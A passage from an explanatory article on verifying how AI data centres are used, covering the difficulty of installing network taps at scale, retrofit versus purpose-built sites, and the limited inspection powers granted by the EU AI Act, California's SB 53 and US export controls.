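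Scher and Thiergart expect that many verification methods will be hard to defend against a determined cheat. Lucid calls scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem. The hardest parts are installing so many devices on the cables and proving that each is installed correctly. RAND's purpose-built data centre avoids some of these problems, but it was designed to protect an honest owner from intruders, so an owner suspected of cheating would still need outside inspectors.

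Whether to retrofit an existing cluster or construct a new building probably depends on what the cluster does. A group of chips that serves customers needs only a few gigabits per second to the outside, so a retrofit needs few taps. Training sends far more data between groups, so the inspector must either enclose the whole cluster or tap much faster links. For the largest training sites, a new building also lets inspectors watch the construction.

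### What the law lets regulators inspect

Existing law gives regulators some access to documents and models, but little access to data-centre networks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Articles 91 and 92 let the European Commission demand information and evaluate a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither article mentions entering a data centre or monitoring its traffic.

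California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but it creates no inspectors. Developers must also report certain incidents to the state, though they have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.

US export controls concern where chips go and who uses them. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved in 2026, would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Location tracking could help find an undeclared data centre, but it wouldn't show what data leaves a declared one. To install a tap, an outside inspector would probably need the operator's consent, a new law or a treaty.
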